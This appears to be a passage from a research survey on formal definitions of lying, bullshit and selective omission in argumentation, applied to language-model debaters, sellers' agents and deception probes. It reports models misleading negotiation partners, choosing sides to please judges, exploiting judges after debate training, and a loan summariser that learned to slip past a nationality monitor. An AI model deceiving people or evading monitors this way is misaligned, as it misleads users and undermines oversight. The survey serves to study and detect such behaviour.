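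The definition's second odd result is harder to accept, because it contradicts Caminada's claim that an agent with all of another's arguments always knows at least as much. Suppose a critic holds C and a further argument D, which attacks C by claiming that the central bank will lend the state the money. If we add the critic's arguments to Alex's, nothing attacks A, because neither Alex nor the critic has heard of the minister's promise. If we add them to Bob's, D defeats C, so B stands and A falls. Alex can keep his verdict against this critic but Bob can't, so the definition doesn't rank Bob at least as high as Alex, even though Bob has all of Alex's arguments. Alex withstands the criticism only because he knows too little for it to affect him. Caminada's informal standard, which compares how many of the relevant arguments each agent has, avoids this problem.

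### How payment affects the kind of dishonesty

The modal definitions describe dishonest acts without explaining why an agent would choose one over another. Caminada says the choice depends on what the speaker gains. In his main example, a financial adviser who earns commission wants clients to hold a specific belief, namely that the products with the highest commission are good investments. The adviser therefore has an incentive to lie or, more likely, to mislead with true statements.

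If the client pays an hourly fee instead, the adviser gains nothing by recommending one product over another, so they have no reason to hide the truth if they know it. But expertise takes time and money to acquire, and clients who need advice usually can't judge its quality. An adviser who only sounds knowledgeable earns the same fee, so they have an incentive to bullshit, like the hourly-paid consultant in Sakama and colleagues' example.

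*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes a similar point about automated systems, arguing that any process fits Frankfurt's idea of bullshit if it produces assertions, is rewarded for sounding convincing and ignores accuracy. But a reward for pleasing the listener can also favor a particular false belief, as a commission can. For example, the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained for customer satisfaction learned to claim more often that a product had the feature the customer wanted. An operator choosing how to reward a seller's agent should therefore check whether any particular false belief would increase the reward.

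Caminada suggests that clients test an adviser on the part of the subject they know well. If the advice is poor there, it is probably poor elsewhere too. But an adviser can prepare by learning what clients are likely to know, so the test works best when the adviser doesn't know what the client can check. Caminada read an article in an international magazine that quoted "may you live in interesting times" as a Chinese saying. No such saying exists in Chinese, but most of the magazine's Western readers believed it did.

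Advisers are also safer repeating familiar arguments, because they can share the blame if everyone turns out to be wrong. Less familiar objections then disappear from discussion. In the 1980s, OPEC, the oil producers' group, began basing members' production quotas on their reported reserves, which were not independently audited. Iraq raised its figure to 100 billion barrels and later to 112.5 billion. Caminada, a member of a group that campaigned about oil depletion, found that officials knew the argument that reserves would last 40 years but not the objection that the data were unreliable, which they tended to dismiss when they heard it. Caminada considers this reasonable, because people who can't assess an argument risk being deceived by it. The same caution would have protected Alex from Bob's half-truth, but it would also make him ignore a sound objection.

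### Debate games

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) studies debates in which a player may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. A later version, *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013), builds the arguments from rules such as p ← not q, which means "p holds if q cannot be shown". Each player has its own rules and keeps a separate list of those it hears from its opponent. The players take turns defeating each other's arguments, and a player that can't reply loses.

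In Sakama's example, a prosecutor claims that a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence, and the prosecutor mentions an eyewitness. The defence then says that the witness isn't credible because it was dark. The prosecutor has no honest reply and is about to lose. Under one of the prosecutor's rules, it was not dark if there was a light that wasn't broken, but the rules also include the fact that the light was broken. The prosecutor still answers that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment.

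Sakama sorts claims by comparing them with the player's answer sets. An answer set is a consistent set of conclusions that the rules support, and some sets of rules have more than one. In simplified form, the classes are:

| Class of claim | Status of the conclusion p | Example of the player's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | In every answer set, for the reason given | p ← not q |
| Misleading | In every answer set, but not for the reason given | p ← not q; p ← q; q |
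| Incredible | In some answer sets but not all | p ← not q; q ← not p |
| Incorrect | In no answer set, but consistent with at least one | p ← not q; q |
| False | Contradicts every answer set | p ← not ¬q; ¬p |

In the first four examples, the player argues that p holds because q cannot be shown. In the last, it argues that p holds because ¬q cannot be shown.

If an agent believes whatever is in all its answer sets, a false claim meets the belief clause of a lie, while incredible and incorrect claims are both bullshit. The prosecutor's last claim is incorrect rather than false, because the prosecutor's own rules don't establish whether it was dark. But the argument also assumes that the light was working, which the prosecutor believes is false. A checker that classifies only the conclusion will miss this false assumption. It will also miss misleading claims, where the speaker believes the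 conclusion but not the reason given for it. A checker should therefore test each premise as well as the conclusion.

Sakama advises a player that wants to win to prefer credible, incredible, incorrect and false claims, in that order. Misleading claims are pointless, because a player that can make one can also make a credible claim with the same conclusion. The order resembles the maxim in BIC that an agent should never lie if bullshit will do.

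Sakama also gives two results about when dishonesty occurs. The first is that every claim in the debate is credible if neither player's rules contain "not", which fits Caminada's view that half-truths need nonmonotonic reasoning. The second is that an honest player always wins if its rules include all of its opponent's and more. Sakama infers that a better-informed player has no reason to be dishonest. But an honest player makes only claims that it believes, so a seller that wants to convince a buyer that a failed batch passed has a reason to be dishonest however much it knows.

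### Suspecting a hidden objection

Applying Sakama's classes requires knowing the speaker's rules, which a listener normally doesn't know. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, give the listener a prediction of the speaker's framework. An argument is dishonest if it is not accepted in the speaker's own framework, and suspicious if it is not accepted in the listener's prediction of that framework, so it can be either one without the other.

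In their example, a student urges a friend to apply to a professor's laboratory because the professor is generous. She doesn't mention that he is also strict, which the friend would dislike. The friend knows that she knows this and accuses her of hiding it. Under the protocol, she must respond at once with an excuse. Takahashi and Yokohama describe three ways the dialogue could continue:

- She says that the professor isn't strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a mediocre report. The friend has heard that some students failed, and she has no reply. The dialogue ends with her being considered dishonest.
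- She admits that he is strict but says that he can help with the friend's promotion. This clears the suspicion.
- She gives the same excuse about her grade, and then dismisses the failures as a rumour, saying that the published results show that everyone passed. Her own framework accepts neither excuse, but together they clear the suspicion.

The procedure therefore tests whether the speaker can answer an accusation. It also classifies an honest speaker who runs out of answers as dishonest.

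The student's opening argument was honest by the formal definition, even though she hid an objection to it. Her framework accepted the argument because she could answer the objection by pointing to the help with promotion. Similarly, a seller's agent that hides a failed pressure test may count as honest if it accepts an argument that the test equipment was faulty. To apply the definition, a checker needs evidence that the agent knew about an objection, as well as the agent's answers to it.

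Another approach is to look for conflicts between a speaker's own arguments. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, use the party game Mafia, in which civilians try to identify a killer among the players, to show faults in an earlier rule of this type. The rule treats it as deception when an innocent civilian accuses one player and then, after hearing more, accuses another. But it misses a killer who claims to be the detective and accuses the real detective, because these two claims are consistent. A liar can also pretend to have changed its mind by inventing an attack between two of its arguments.

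Arisaka and colleagues solve this by having each listener give priority to arguments it knows are factual. The detective, who knows who the killer is, can then detect the lie, but the ordinary civilian still cannot. A buyer's agent would likewise need its own source of reliable information, such as the inspection register.

Sarkadi also models what the speaker believes about the listener, in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020). In one of the chapter's dialogue games, a Deceiver tries to get an Interrogator to accept a story, while the Interrogator tries to find out the truth. Each builds arguments using a model of which arguments, attacks and supporting reasons the other knows, which is similar to the information Bob needed about Alex. The interrogation model represents how a listener might detect deception, but it has no implementation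 and does not represent uncertainty about the other agent. The car-sale model with Donald and Ivan has an implementation and represents this uncertainty, but it does not represent detection. Sarkadi adds that neither model lets a Deceiver manipulate its target through the environment. They would therefore not cover a seller's agent that plants a misleading document for the buyer to find.

### When hiding an argument is allowed

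The rules of strategic argumentation allow players to hide arguments. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) describes two players who each have a private set of arguments and share a common set. On each turn, a player moves some of its private arguments into the common set to give the disputed claim the status that player wants. A player that can't do this loses.

A player can win the game by saying less, even when every available argument is honest. Suppose both players know the facts a, d and f, and the proponent wants to establish b. It can use the rule a ⇒ b, or the two rules d ⇒ c and c ⇒ b. The opponent privately holds c ⇒ e and (e, f) ⇒ ¬b. If the proponent uses only the first rule, it wins, because the opponent cannot derive e. If it also reveals the other two rules, the opponent can use c to derive e, and then e and f to derive ¬b.

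Disclosure can also expose a lie. In another of their examples, a murder suspect says that someone stole his ID card, which the prosecutor found near the scene. When the prosecutor says that only the suspect was nearby, he replies that he was at a certain facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so his two claims conflict. The lie was exposed only because a further accusation made him reveal his alibi. A buyer's agent that doubts a report can similarly ask about details the report would imply.

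Governatori and colleagues think it is harsh to call a player dishonest for hiding an objection to its own argument, because no player knows every argument and the hidden objection may itself be unsound. They do prohibit a player from presenting arguments it doesn't have, which they compare to bullshit, and they have an adjudicator reject such arguments. Their position makes sense in a trial, where each side expects the other to present a partial case, but it is less convincing for an inspection report, which a buyer normally expects to be complete.

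They also cite work showing that, when players reveal their arguments in a single simultaneous move, honesty is the best policy only in very restrictive circumstances. Other work they cite shows that the chance of catching a lie approaches 1 as players play more games. A seller that expects to deal with the same buyer many times therefore has more reason to be honest than one making a single sale.

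An agent can also betray its own client without asserting anything false. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, describes a player that has a winning reply in reserve but deliberately plays an extra argument that defeats that reply. Maher proposes allowing only minimal moves, in which every argument is needed to achieve the player's aim for that turn. He proves that this rule never harms an honest player, because for every move with unnecessary arguments there is a minimal move that does at least as well. Under the rule, planning a collusive game that looks honest also takes more computation in the worst case than playing honestly. This gives little protection in a small dispute, where a computer can try every move.

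An auditor can use the public arguments alone to check that a move was minimal. Maher also keeps an older rule that a player may not give up while it still has a move. To check this rule, the auditor needs the player's private arguments, which a symbolic agent can supply from its stored rules. For a language-model agent, the auditor would have to reconstruct them from the agent's prompt, memory and tool logs.

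## Dishonest debaters built from language models

An auditor can read a symbolic debater's private arguments in its stored rules, but a language model has no fixed set of arguments because it produces them on request. If someone asks it for an objection to the claim that batch 7 is fit for sale, it will usually find one, even if it would never have raised the objection unprompted. The number of arguments it hides therefore depends on which arguments it is said to have. It hides thousands in every exchange if it has every argument that some prompt could draw out, but none if it has only those it has already written down.

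Proofs about symbolic debates also rely on a fixed set of arguments. A later volume of the argumentation handbook by Castagna and colleagues includes a theorem that a dialogue gives the same verdict as the argument graph built from what the participants revealed. The theorem assumes that the participants are honest and sensible and make every move available to them. It is hard to say when a model has made every available move if it can always generate another argument.

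### Eliciting a debater's own arguments

A checker can instead count an argument as the model's own if the model produces it reliably when it has no side to defend. The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the agent with its documents and memory, but remove the side it has to defend and any reward for winning. Ask for the considerations that bear on the disputed claim, with the same length limit as in the debate. Repeat this 20 times.
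2. Keep the arguments that appear in at least 15 of the runs, treating different wordings of an argument as one.
3. Decide, for each pair of arguments, whether one attacks the other.
4. Label the graph as accepted, rejected or abstained, and ask a neutral copy directly whether it believes the claim.
5. Have the agent argue its side several times, and compare what it says with the graph.

The agent "has but hides" an argument if the argument bears on the dispute and appears in most of the neutral runs but few of the debate runs. Both kinds of run must have the same length limit, or the agent may seem to hide an argument that it had no room for.

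Step 4 includes a direct question because the model may not have drawn the conclusion that its arguments support. If the model's answer conflicts with the label, the checker should treat the agent's claim in the debate as a possible mistake, or suspect an error in the graph.

Arisaka and colleagues similarly compare a symbolic agent's public arguments with the listener's model of what that agent thinks. They determine which arguments are acceptable in each whole graph before comparing only the arguments in question, because an argument's status can depend on arguments outside the comparison.

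The wording of the neutral prompt matters too. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, and with hostile instructions only 10% to 19% did. Yet the models ended with their original answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A hostile prompt would therefore add many disagreements to the graph that rarely change a model's answer. Debate can also change a model's actual view, though. After pushback, Qwen3.8-27B usually lowered its rating of its own earlier position from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". A checker should repeat the elicitation after each round, so that a change of mind does not look like a lie.

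### Lies, bullshit and omissions on a small graph

Suppose the seller's agent produces four arguments about batch 7 in the neutral runs:

- **P:** The batch is fit for sale, because it passed the visual check.
- **Q:** The visual check isn't enough, because the batch failed the pressure test.
- **R:** The failed test doesn't count, because a technician reported that the gauge was faulty.
- **S:** The technician was wrong, because the gauge passed a calibration check that day.

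S attacks R, R attacks Q, and Q attacks P. Nothing attacks S, so S and Q are accepted, and R and P are rejected. Neutral copies of the agent also say that the batch is not fit for sale.

| What the agent does in the debate | What the comparison shows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the batch is fit for sale | P is rejected, and neutral copies disbelieve it | Lie, if the agent intends the buyer to believe it |
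| Says that the inspector was badly trained | No neutral run mentions this, and neutral copies have no view on it | Bullshit |
| Admits the failed test, truthfully reports the technician's complaint and leaves out S | S is accepted and appears in nearly every neutral run, but is missing from the debate | Half-truth by selective omission |

In the last case the buyer has P, Q and R but not S. The buyer therefore accepts R, rejects Q and accepts P, and concludes that the batch is fit for sale. Bob misled Alex about the bank in the same way.

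One error in the graph can produce a false finding of any of these classes. Suppose an honest seller has never heard of the calibration check, so it has only P, Q and R and believes that the batch is fit for sale. If the extraction program misses R's attack on Q, P comes out as rejected and the honest claim looks like a lie. In the full graph, if the program wrongly adds an attack by R on S, the agent can abstain from all four arguments, and its lie looks like bullshit. If the agent mentions the calibration check in different words and the program doesn't match them, the agent can appear to have omitted it.

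These errors add up. If the program independently misses each of the three attacks in the full graph with probability 0.1, it will wrongly label P as accepted about 18% of the time. That is one reason to ask the agent directly as well.

### How well programs extract the graph

Research on argumentation frameworks typically assumes that the arguments and attacks are already given, as *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) points out. Finding them in ordinary text, a task called argument mining, is difficult even for people. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three people with expertise in EU politics classified 481 pairs of arguments as attack, support or neither. Their agreement beyond chance (κ) ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, so there is often no undisputed answer to check a program against. Asking a model the same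 question in several wordings and taking a vote helps a little, with gains of 2% to 8% in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026).

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, built a system that turns the text of a debate into a graph and calculates how strong each argument is. With plain prompting, 17.75% of the attacks they extracted were by speakers on their own arguments. This fell to 7.17% when they also used the model's output probabilities. Speakers rarely argue against themselves, so many of these attacks are probably errors.

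The strengths allow a checker to measure how much an omission matters. In the formula that Alfano and colleagues use, an argument that has attackers but no supporters ends up with the strength

ρ = τ/(1 + α²)

where τ is its initial strength and α is the total final strength of its attackers. Suppose P starts at 0.7, Q at 0.9, R at 0.6 and S at 0.9. S keeps its 0.9, which reduces R to 0.33, leaves Q at 0.81 and brings P down to 0.42. If the agent hides S, P rises to 0.49. If it also hides the failed pressure test, nothing attacks P, which stays at 0.7. By this measure, hiding S has a small effect and hiding the test has a large one, although under accept-or-reject labelling either omission reverses the verdict. The parties would need to agree on which method to use, and on where the initial strengths come from.

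Checking the graph with another language model catches most structural faults but introduces new errors. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted defects such as missing fields and circular support in 112 human-annotated graphs. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught at least 93% of each type in all three runs. But it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6% of them when given the same input again. It flagged graphs more often when they contained an exception, and it sometimes misread a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. R is such an exception, since it stops the failed test from counting. Bąba and Chudziak recommend using an ordinary program to check the structure, which takes about a millisecond, and a language model only for what the program cannot judge, such as whether the graph matches the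 text.

Other systems use argument graphs to decide whether a claim is true. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a model generates arguments for and against a claim, and a formula combines their strengths into a verdict. On one set of claims, the best version of this method raised the accuracy of Mixtral, an older model, from 77% with direct questions to 81%, but lowered that of Gemma 2 9B from 78% to 73%. *MArgE* (2025) merges the graphs of several models, which may help find the truth but would make it impossible to tell which arguments a particular speaker had. Neither system tests whether a graph matches what a model believes, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well an elicited graph would detect a dishonest debater.

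### Arguing against one's own belief

Most experiments with dishonest debaters come from research on overseeing AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two such systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Experiments usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, without checking what either believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured the beliefs first. They asked four models, now outdated, 300 questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently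 across rewordings. The models then debated in pairs, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. In the main format, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, and each argued both sides of every question.

All four models won more often when they defended the answer they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, without being told what the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they note that this may not apply to language models.

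Another possible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to agree with the four debaters on moral questions. They would then win more often when arguing for their own beliefs, even if they argued no better. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended it. A stronger test would have two models that disagree about a question each defend the same answer to the same judge.

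Carro and colleagues also described to each model a judge whose values conflicted with the model's belief, then let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but they rarely switched without the description. A seller's agent with information about what a buyer hopes to hear might choose its claims in the same way.

### A false case built from true facts

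In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), both debaters had the same evidence and neither could invent any. For each of four detective stories, one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater opened with story facts that the researchers had selected because they favoured its side, then made its accusation, and finally replied to the other. The model that planned the arguments had the solution to the mystery, which contradicted the case against the innocent suspect.

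The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions returned to information from the opening to anchor the judge's view, some were longer, some used technical jargon, and some contained logical fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. Rewriting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so an average debater using these techniques might have less effect.

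Speaking order mattered more than the rewriting. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. In Carro and colleagues' turn-based debates, the language-model judge instead favoured the second speaker. Anyone using a debate to settle a dispute should therefore run it in both orders.

### One adviser or two

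In a debate, at least, an opponent can expose a false case. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with advice from a single model. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true or false. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite answers and cited sources. In the single-adviser condition, one copy argued for an answer that was right half the time.

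Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. But when the single adviser argued against a right answer, only 49.3% of people kept it. In debates, where one side always argued for the wrong answer, people abandoned a right answer in 12% to 20% of cases, depending on how confident they had been.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the debater on unfamiliar scientific topics. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which still left more than four in ten verdicts wrong. Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser.

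Debates helped language-model judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. A buyer that wants its own agent to judge between rival sellers should first test the agent on disputes with known answers.

### Whether an assigned debater is lying

A debater seems to meet all three clauses of the modal definition of a lie when it accuses a suspect it believes innocent and wants the judge to agree. Carro and colleagues also count defending a position one believes to be false as lying. In their prompts, they tell the debaters that winning is the main objective and forbid them to concede.

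The modal definition does not distinguish communicating a sentence from asserting it. If everyone knows that the organisers assigned the sides, a debater who says "the gardener did it" is not presenting this as their own view, any more than someone reading a sentence from a worksheet is. Heidenreich reports a related argument that agent languages should not include a "lie" message, because an agent that publicly announces it is lying cannot really lie. The rules of a debate reveal less than such an announcement, because the judge learns from them that a debater may be defending a falsehood but not which debater it is.

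Viebahn's commitment-based definition of lying gives a clearer answer. If the judge demands proof that the debater knows the gardener did it, the debater can consistently reply that it was assigned this side. It has therefore only taken a position for the sake of argument, without the commitment that lying requires. The same reply does not work for "the gardener's boots were muddy", because the judges in the detective study had not read the story and depended on the debaters for the facts, which the rules required them to take from the story. A debater that invents the muddy boots is therefore lying, whichever side it was assigned.

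Debaters with assigned positions still have duties to the judge, and so do the organisers, who should disclose that they assigned the sides. Debaters should present only evidence they believe to be accurate, and withdraw it if it turns out to be false. They should also quote in context, since *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists accurate quotations used out of context among the ways models can mislead. Whether they must disclose unfavourable evidence depends on whether the other side has it too. When both sides have the same documents, the opponent can supply what a debater leaves out. If only one side has the failed pressure test, the opponent can't do this, so the rules should require both sides to disclose their documents before the debate.

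Assigning sides also affects what the debaters say. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording until both sides defended much the same position.

Being assigned a position doesn't excuse a seller's agent whose operator privately tells it to argue that every batch is good. An assignment changes what a statement means only if the listener knows about it, and the buyer, who hasn't agreed to a debate, takes the inspection report as a factual account. Even in an open debate, a judge who concludes that the innocent suspect is guilty has been misled under the behavioural definition, whether or not anyone lied.

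### What a judge can detect from the transcript

The transcript can show signs of each class, but the judge needs other evidence to confirm it:

| Class | What the transcript can show | What else the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about the conclusion | A contradiction, if the debater makes one | Evidence of what the debater believes |
| Invented evidence | A challenge from the opponent | The source |
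| Bullshit | Weak or missing answers to challenges | Evidence that the debater has no view |
| Selective omission | The missing argument, if the opponent supplies it | Evidence that the debater had the argument |

A judge can find contradictions and unanswered challenges in the transcript, but cannot tell from the transcript alone whether dishonesty caused them, because an honest debater may also contradict itself by mistake or fail to think of a reply.

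People easily miss even visible faults. In the detective study, 30% of participants correctly identified which side Liu and colleagues had manipulated, and 11% identified the technique. Of those who identified the manipulated side, 48% accepted its accusation, compared with 63% of the others. The researchers asked about biased argument rather than lying, and only after the verdict, so a judge warned in advance might do better.

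An opponent cannot always expose a dishonest argument. Sakama's result that a better-informed honest player always wins assumes that the player can find its winning reply. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. For example, a seller might base its case on hundreds of test readings, one of which is wrong, and the buyer's agent might not find the error in time. Training may make this worse. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained through debate will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

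A judge that can see the probabilities a model gave to its own words might learn more than it would from the text alone. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores for a student's essay and another criticised the argument. A separate model flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions. Low or unstable word probabilities helped separate the flagged arguments from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the first debater and 0.634 for the critic. Despite the title, the researchers neither asked the debaters to lie nor measured what they believed. The result concerns badly supported arguments, and a debater could build a well-supported case for a conclusion it disbelieves.

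Judges may do better by concentrating on the evidence. Among participants in the detective study who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The more accurate group may have just been more careful readers. An organiser could test whether focusing on evidence helps by asking judges to check each piece before they give a verdict.

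## One negotiation checked under all three kinds of definition

The following negotiation is invented. On Monday a buyer's agent asks about 200 valves from batch 7. The seller's agent, a language model with instructions to close the sale, sends four messages:

1. "The parts passed inspection." The agent has a credence of 0.1 in this, and the batch failed.
2. "Delivery takes four days." The agent's credence is 0.5. The valves do arrive in four days.
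3. "No customer complained this month." This is true, and the agent believes it, but the seller served only two customers.
4. "I will hold this price until Friday." The agent has no tool that can hold a price, although copies of it say under neutral questioning that the price will hold.

The seller's system raises its prices on Wednesday, so the buyer pays more when it orders on Thursday. Afterwards the buyer's operator runs copies of its own agent with and without each message and asks what they believe:

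| Message | Belief tested | Credence without | Credence with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The batch passed | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 further from the truth |
| Delivery | The valves will arrive in four days | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 closer to the truth |
| Complaints | The seller served at least 20 customers this month | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 further from the truth |
| Price | Monday's price will still be available on Thursday | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 further from the truth |

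The verdicts below use belief cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8. They assume that the seller agreed to make only true reports and to support them when challenged, and that the buyer challenges the first two messages.

| Message | Definition | Verdict | Evidence needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Mentalistic | Lie | The agent's credence; a test of whether it wanted the buyer to believe the report | Whether the buyer believed it |
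| Inspection | Behavioural | Deceptive | The inspection result; the buyer's beliefs with and without the message | Whether the agent lied or misread the result |
| Inspection | Commitment-based | Broken: the report is false and the seller has no certificate | The message log; the inspection register | Why the seller made a false report |
| Delivery | Mentalistic | Bullshit | Repeated measurements that keep the credence between the cut-offs | That the guess was right |
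| Delivery | Behavioural | Not deceptive | The arrival date; the buyer's beliefs | That the agent was guessing |
| Delivery | Commitment-based | Truth kept, evidence missing | The log; the arrival date; an agreed standard of evidence | The guess, if nobody challenges it |
| Complaints | Mentalistic | Half-truth, if the agent wanted the buyer to infer a large customer base | What the agent believed and wanted the buyer to infer | Whether the buyer drew the inference |
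| Complaints | Behavioural | Deceptive about the number of customers | The sales records; a test of the right belief | Whether the agent wanted the inference |
| Complaints | Commitment-based | Kept | The log; the complaints record | The false implication |
| Price | Mentalistic | Sincere promise | What the agent believed about its tools and meant to do | That the agent could not keep it |
| Price | Behavioural | Deceptive | The price history; the buyer's beliefs | That the agent was wrong about its own abilities |
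| Price | Commitment-based | Infeasible on Monday, broken on Thursday | The tool list for the first verdict; the log and the price charged for the second | Whether the agent knew |

Only the inspection message fails under all three definitions. The delivery message fails the mentalistic test, although it did not harm the buyer. The price message cost the buyer money but passes that test.

Whether the delivery message counts as deceptive under the behavioural definition depends on what the buyer's belief is compared with. Suppose the seller's shipping records show that half its parcels take longer than four days. A buyer that had read them would have a credence of 0.5, so the message moved this buyer 0.40 away from the belief that the evidence supported. If the parties extended Tarsney's standard to private records, the message would count as deceptive even though it moved the buyer towards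 the truth.

Sometimes the agents' private notes provide evidence without a rerun. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and misled a GPT-5.1 buyer about it. In its private reasoning, the seller calculated a profit of 2.6 on one offer and favoured pushing for more, so it evidently knew its cost. The buyer relied on the false claim in its own private reasoning. The seller then rejected an offer of 26, which would have earned it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and there was no sale. Such notes support a mentalistic verdict on the seller and a behavioural one on the buyer, but only a rerun can show what the buyer would have believed without the claim.

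Combining the verdicts into one honesty score would hide the differences between them. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had a judge model rate bargaining agents from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and withholding information without lying scored 2. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model. An average of 1 could come from an agent that always misleads with true statements, or from one that lies half the time and withholds information the other half. The judge saw both price limits, which a buyer in a real negotiation would not.

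### Getting test cases with reliable labels

An operator should test the checker on messages whose correct verdicts the operator already knows. This is easy for commitments, because the operator can write a log in which a delivery arrives late, but much harder for mentalistic verdicts. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

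Suppose a tester tells a model that it is a seller, gives it the failed inspection result and offers it a commission. The model reports a pass, but it may regard the exercise as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to encounter the MASK benchmark's prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious. A tester could still ask models such questions about the invented sale and reject scenarios they find unbelievable.

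A believable prompt creates a different problem, because the model may accept it as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini.

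This affects tests that researchers still use. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) evaluates probes partly on a game in which a model must convince the user of a claim about itself, such as that it is human. The claim contradicts a belief of the model's that the researchers established earlier, so the label "lie" is correct only if the model still holds that belief after receiving the instruction. Similarly, if the prompt in a test sale raised the agent's credence in a pass from 0.1 to 0.9, a tester who still labelled its report a lie would penalise a checker for correctly classifying the report as not a lie.

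Training can also produce misleading text without a plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor or might just have acquired a habit. A seller's agent that learned from past sales to mention the absence of complaints would be equally hard to classify as deceptive or not.

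Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers can train a false belief into a model, but they must then check that the model really holds it. They can study agents that take real actions, but actions in real tasks also have more possible innocent explanations. Or they can hope that a detector trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. That may be true, but nobody can confirm it without labelled examples of strategic deception.

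### Progress since 2025

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever it intends. In one test, they asked models multiple-choice questions and kept only those a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. This gave them lies with direct evidence of what the model believed before the hint, although the hint could have changed some of those beliefs.

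They also tested whether a probe detects more than the visible text shows. Two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. Without the written reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Nobody had to train or instruct these models to lie. All the probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, a judge model labelled the answers by whether they were false, so the labels identify lies only if the models knew the truth.

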